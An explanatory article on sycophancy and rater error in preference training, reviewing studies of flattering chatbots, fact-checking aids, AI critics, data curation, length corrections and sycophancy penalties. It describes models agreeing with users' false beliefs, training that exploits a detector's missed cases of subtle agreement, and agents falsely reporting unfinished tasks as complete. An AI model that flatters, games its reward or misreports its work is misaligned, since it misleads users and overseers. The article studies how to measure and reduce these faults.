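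The sycophantic personas didn't score significantly better than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants generally considered more supportive answers warmer, up to a level that affirmed the user but kept some balance. In most conditions, answers more flattering than that seemed less warm. Users' approval may therefore push a chatbot more toward mild agreement than toward open flattery, which fits the complaints about GPT-4o when its flattery became obvious.

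Hurry probably doesn't explain Naveed and Fain's result. They offered about $20 an hour, and their topics had no right answer for participants to look up. But participants may have objected to the objective persona's tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. The researchers also measured accuracy in separate tests, so the ratings don't show that people prefer an answer they can see is wrong.

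### Sycophancy in a 2026 model

In those separate tests, GPT-5.4-mini was quite sycophantic without any instruction to agree. One set of questions offered two options, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. The baseline matched it 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the subject. When a user said they liked a piece of writing or a math solution, the baseline's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 95% of the cases where the two differed.

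Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After the challenges, the baseline answered 59.6% of the questions correctly and the objective persona answered 81.9% correctly. On ordinary knowledge questions with no pressure, the two were about equally accurate (54.3% and 53.0%), so the baseline probably made many of its TruthfulQA errors by giving in to the user rather than from lack of knowledge.

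These figures come from one small model, and GPT-4o judged some of the answers. They also can't be compared directly with Sharma and colleagues' 2024 results because the tests differ. Naveed and Fain suspect that ordinary training already makes a model agreeable, but they didn't examine how OpenAI trained this one, so they can't connect its agreeableness to raters.

Arena has begun to measure some behavior without relying on votes alone. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, counts failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion" in real sessions where AI agents carry out tasks. A user might well approve of an agent that wrongly reports that it has finished a job, so such a measure could catch errors that voters would reward.

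## Remedies that have been tested

Giving raters more time or pay is the obvious remedy for rushed rating, but nobody seems to have published a trial of either for preference labeling. Researchers have more often tried to make checking easier, for example by having software gather evidence before the rater judges an answer.

### Evidence beside the claim

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared human raters with an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users. Raters recruited on Prolific researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. The AI searched the web and selected quotations before giving its verdict. The Prolific raters agreed with higher-quality raters 75.1% of the time, and the AI agreed with those same higher-quality raters 87.7% of the time.

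The team then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work and measured their accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3%) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters, even though they saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken.

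Two other studies of fact-checking had similar results. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too heavily on AI explanations that were wrong, and according to Jain and colleagues, retrieved passages avoided this. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations that quoted the evidence and connected it to the claim did not lead people to follow bad advice more often. That paper warns that cherry-picked quotations could still be very persuasive. Invented quotations were very persuasive in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

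In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unaided accuracy to practice. But raters in the later round judged about 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first, so some of the improvement could have come from spending nearly twice as long on each sentence. Less accurate raters may also have dropped out.

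A 500-word answer has about 25 sentences. Checking them all would take one rater an hour at the faster of these speeds and almost two hours at the slower one. A rater with a five-minute timer could check at most two sentences.

Answers can also be written so that they are easier to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared answers that quoted their sources with answers that paraphrased them more freely. The freer answers seemed more fluent, but raters took longer to evaluate how well the citations covered them. Developers who asked for quotations would make checking faster, but hurried raters might prefer the more fluent paraphrases.

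### Critiques, experts and the option to abstain

Software can also point out possible errors to raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". However, some of the bugs the models reported did not exist, which could mislead a rater into rejecting good code. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

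Raters choose which critique they prefer, so a critique could win by sounding thorough. The number of bugs found is better evidence, but neither measure shows whether labels made with a critic's help produce a better reward model. AI suggestions can also replace the rater's opinion where there is no bug to find. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labeling task were drawn toward a language model's suggestions. The paper notes that specialists might resist them better.

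Hiring domain experts reduces the need for outside help but costs more. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, researchers paid experts $250 an hour and asked them whether each answer was correct, separately from which one they preferred. At the 25 minutes per answer that Kabir and colleagues spent on programming answers, checking one answer would cost about $104. Crowdworkers in the tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues received 30 pence for scoring a pair. The benchmark had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the separate question or the expertise improved the labels.

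Letting raters abstain also hasn't been tested in a trial. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) let raters who had no idea how to evaluate a pair skip it if they gave a reason, but did not compare them with raters who had to choose. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" as an option and counted it as a wrong answer, so their accuracy figures can't show whether abstaining improved the remaining labels.

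An abstain button is useful only if raters' pay gives them a reason to use it. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they said they were unsure. If a right answer earns G and a wrong one costs L, answering pays on average when the chance of being right exceeds L / (G + L). When G and L are equal, this threshold is 50%, so a rater never loses on average by guessing between two options. To make her abstain unless she is at least 75% sure, a wrong answer would have to cost 30 cents if a right one still earned 10. Even then, she would abstain only if she had doubts, and a false date in a fluent response may not raise any.

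That study also stopped participants from answering until enough time had passed to read the text at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds. A minimum time, the opposite of the deadlines that raters describe, could discourage skimming, but a rater can let the time pass without checking anything.

The conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about raters who write their own prompts suggests having someone else judge the responses to each prompt, but this remedy is also untested.

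### From better labels to a better reward model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how raters' checking affects a reward model. The starting model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. The same raters then reviewed three similar batches of preference pairs under different conditions, and the researchers retrained the model on each batch.

| What the raters had | Average benchmark score |
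|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also written guidance on what mattered for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

In the last condition, raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it, and they could not leave the decision to an AI. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided judgments is too small to mean much, because the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain of 3.2 points with tools is much larger, but it could come from the tools, the extra time they take, or practice if the raters did that batch last. The experiment measured overall benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the checked labels favored length or confidence less.

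In one study, adding 12 million preference pairs with their original, unchecked labels did not improve the reward model. When the pairs were curated first, scores kept rising as the data grew. For the curation, raters verified a small set of pairs, and AI judges used similar verified examples as a guide when relabeling others. In a separate comparison, AI judges without those examples raised the score by only 0.1.

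Some pairs that failed the curation improved the model after the researchers swapped the winner and the loser, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards. Rushed raters may have made some of these errors, but AI judges had labeled much of the public data.

Curated data also seems to have reduced the influence of style. On RM-Bench, the first Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 42.4 points lower when style favored the wrong answer than when it favored the right one. Its Llama-based successor of the same size scored 86.5% and 97.0%, a gap of 10.5 points. A version built on Qwen3-8B with the same curated data scored only 70.1% when style favored the wrong answer, so the starting model still matters. The Llama-based successor still preferred a confident tone in tests by Fein and colleagues.

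Raters can also give more information per judgment. In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in two answers, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain comparison. The model that wrote an answer then revised its disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version over the one before.

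Human judges preferred the model trained on highlighted passages to one trained on plain comparisons. Its Elo score was 169 points higher, which implies that it would win about 73% of the time, though the confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%. The judges gave only overall preferences, so the result doesn't show that training on highlighted passages reduced errors. The researchers also annotated only 277 answers and used a small model (8 billion parameters).

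The method also helps with superficial signals. Two versions that differ by one revised passage tend to be similar in length and format, so the label has to reflect the revision. Developers could get similarly matched pairs by editing answers deliberately. But raters can highlight only the problems they notice, so a convincing false sentence would stay in both versions.

Balancing existing labels is a cruder way to remove a style preference, and it had mixed results in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

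### Correcting for length

Developers can also correct the reward model without changing the labels. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one to capture the effect of length and the other to score quality. Both methods assume that reward rises linearly with length, but Zhao and colleagues found that it flattens out after about 100 tokens.

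Their own method uses a small network to fit a curve that predicts the reward from length alone. They train the reward model to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve, and alternate between the two steps to keep the curve up to date. To test the corrections, they used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a policy on the new labels. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of the model before preference training.

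| Correction | Agrees with raters who chose the longer answer | Agrees with raters who chose the shorter answer | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 61.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 62.9% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 63.2% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 67.3% |

The fitted curve lowered the reward model's overall accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%, and cut the answers' length by almost a third. It also raised scores on two other benchmarks, one for conversation and one for following instructions, while the fixed penalty lowered them. These results all come from one set of preference labels, and no people judged the answers.

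A length correction may also push the policy toward another fault, such as the overconfidence in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. Correcting for length or formatting would not remove reward models' preference for the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues estimate that this preference accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual language models.

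### Penalizing agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a penalty for flattery from the reward model's own internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. The corrected reward is

original reward − λ × sycophancy score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

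Papadatos and Freedman then had a chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, comment on 300 poems that a supposed reader said they liked or disliked, and kept the comment with the highest reward out of up to 32. Choosing from more comments made the chosen comment depend more on the reader's opinion under the original reward, and less under the corrected one. The test did not include reinforcement learning. It also measured only flattery, not accuracy, because there is no correct opinion of a poem. Papadatos and Freedman leave to future work the question of how much the penalty harms other qualities.

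Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how large such a penalty should be. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers that agree with a false belief, and m₀ the average over those that correct it. Training increases agreement when m₁ is larger than m₀. To prevent this, the penalty on agreeing answers has to be at least

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the earlier example, where one agreeing answer in a hundred scores very highly, the formula gives no penalty at β = 1. At β = 3, it gives a penalty of 0.47, which keeps agreement at 50%. Without it, agreement would rise to 80%.

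Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy, this penalty gives the one closest, by KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how corrections do. But it only stops sycophancy from growing, so a chatbot that already agreed with half of users' mistakes would keep doing so. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computing, and a single λ for all prompts would keep only average sycophancy from rising. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

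Applying the penalty also requires judging whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Without the second judgment, the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right. A detector has to make both judgments, and training can exploit its mistakes.

Suppose that half of the starting answers correct a user's mistake, 45% openly agree with it, and 5% agree subtly, by mentioning only the facts that support it. Raters prefer either kind of agreement to a correction 60% of the time, which gives agreement a reward lead of 0.41. The developer subtracts 0.41 from every answer that the detector flags, but the detector misses the subtle ones. At β = 5, agreement rises from 50% to 62%, while the share of answers flagged falls from 45% to 34%. At β = 10, agreement reaches 87%, but the detector flags only 12% of answers. Agreement rises because training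 favors the subtle answers that the starting policy already gave.

### Checked rewards, rubrics and AI judges

Developers can avoid using raters' preferences when a program can check the result, such as a final answer in mathematics or code that has to pass tests. Flattery and length don't raise the reward if it depends only on correctness, as in the control runs by Wen and colleagues. But a weak check, such as their reward for passing the two easiest tests, can accept wrong answers, as a hurried rater can.

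Program-checked rewards also don't cover most of what people ask chatbots for. No program can verify whether advice about a family quarrel is sensible, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that simple rules often fail to capture complex preferences.

Written rubrics extend checking to such questions by breaking quality into points that a person or a model can assess. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based judge using written criteria chose the right answer to 84.6% of the factual questions in RewardBench 2, while an ordinary reward model based on a Llama model of the same size scored 81.3%. But a rubric that rewards coverage can also reward length, and Microsoft AI's rubrics did encourage longer answers.

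AI judges don't get tired or lose pay for running over time, but there is good evidence that they share raters' preference for length. Zhao and colleagues had to use a version of their benchmark that corrects GPT-4's verdicts for this preference. The evidence that AI judges prefer a confident tone is less direct. Skywork's second reward model learned mostly from labels that AI judges had selected or corrected, and it scored hedged answers lower. But those judges had worked from human examples, so the preference could have come from the AI judges or the human examples.

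AI judges can also favor qualities that people value less. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave personalized answers an average preference score of 4.02, while people gave them 3.18. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38. AI judges also considered 40% to 60% of the personal details relevant, compared with about 20% for people. The AI judge seems to have valued visible tailoring more than people did, though only three people did the rating.

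People and AI judges may work best together if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to a majority vote of raters. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Each of the 280 sentences needed several raters, but the other 85% needed none. The risk is that nobody checks the sentences where the AI is confident and wrong.

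### What a correction may take away

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preference for longer answers may be partly genuine. If so, a reward model whose scores have no correlation with length ignores part of what users value. The same objection applies to formatting, which makes instructions easier to follow, and even to agreement, since a grieving person may reasonably want support rather than an assessment.

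In their results, GPT-4 rated the shorter answers from the policy trained with the fitted curve higher, even though it tends to favor long answers, so the lost text probably added little to the answers as GPT-4 rates them. However, GPT-4 doesn't have to complete a task with the answer, as a user does. A better test would give people equally correct answers from a corrected and an uncorrected chatbot, then measure how well they carry out the instructions or remember the facts, as well as which answer they prefer. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Papadatos and Freedman ran such a test.

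A single correction is also unlikely to suit everyone. A formatting penalty strong enough to please the minority of Community Alignment raters who preferred paragraphs to lists would displease most of the others. Zhao and colleagues mention a method that adjusts the correction to the prompt, which could allow a long answer to a request for an essay and a short one to a request for a date. This would help less when two people ask the same question but want different amounts of detail.
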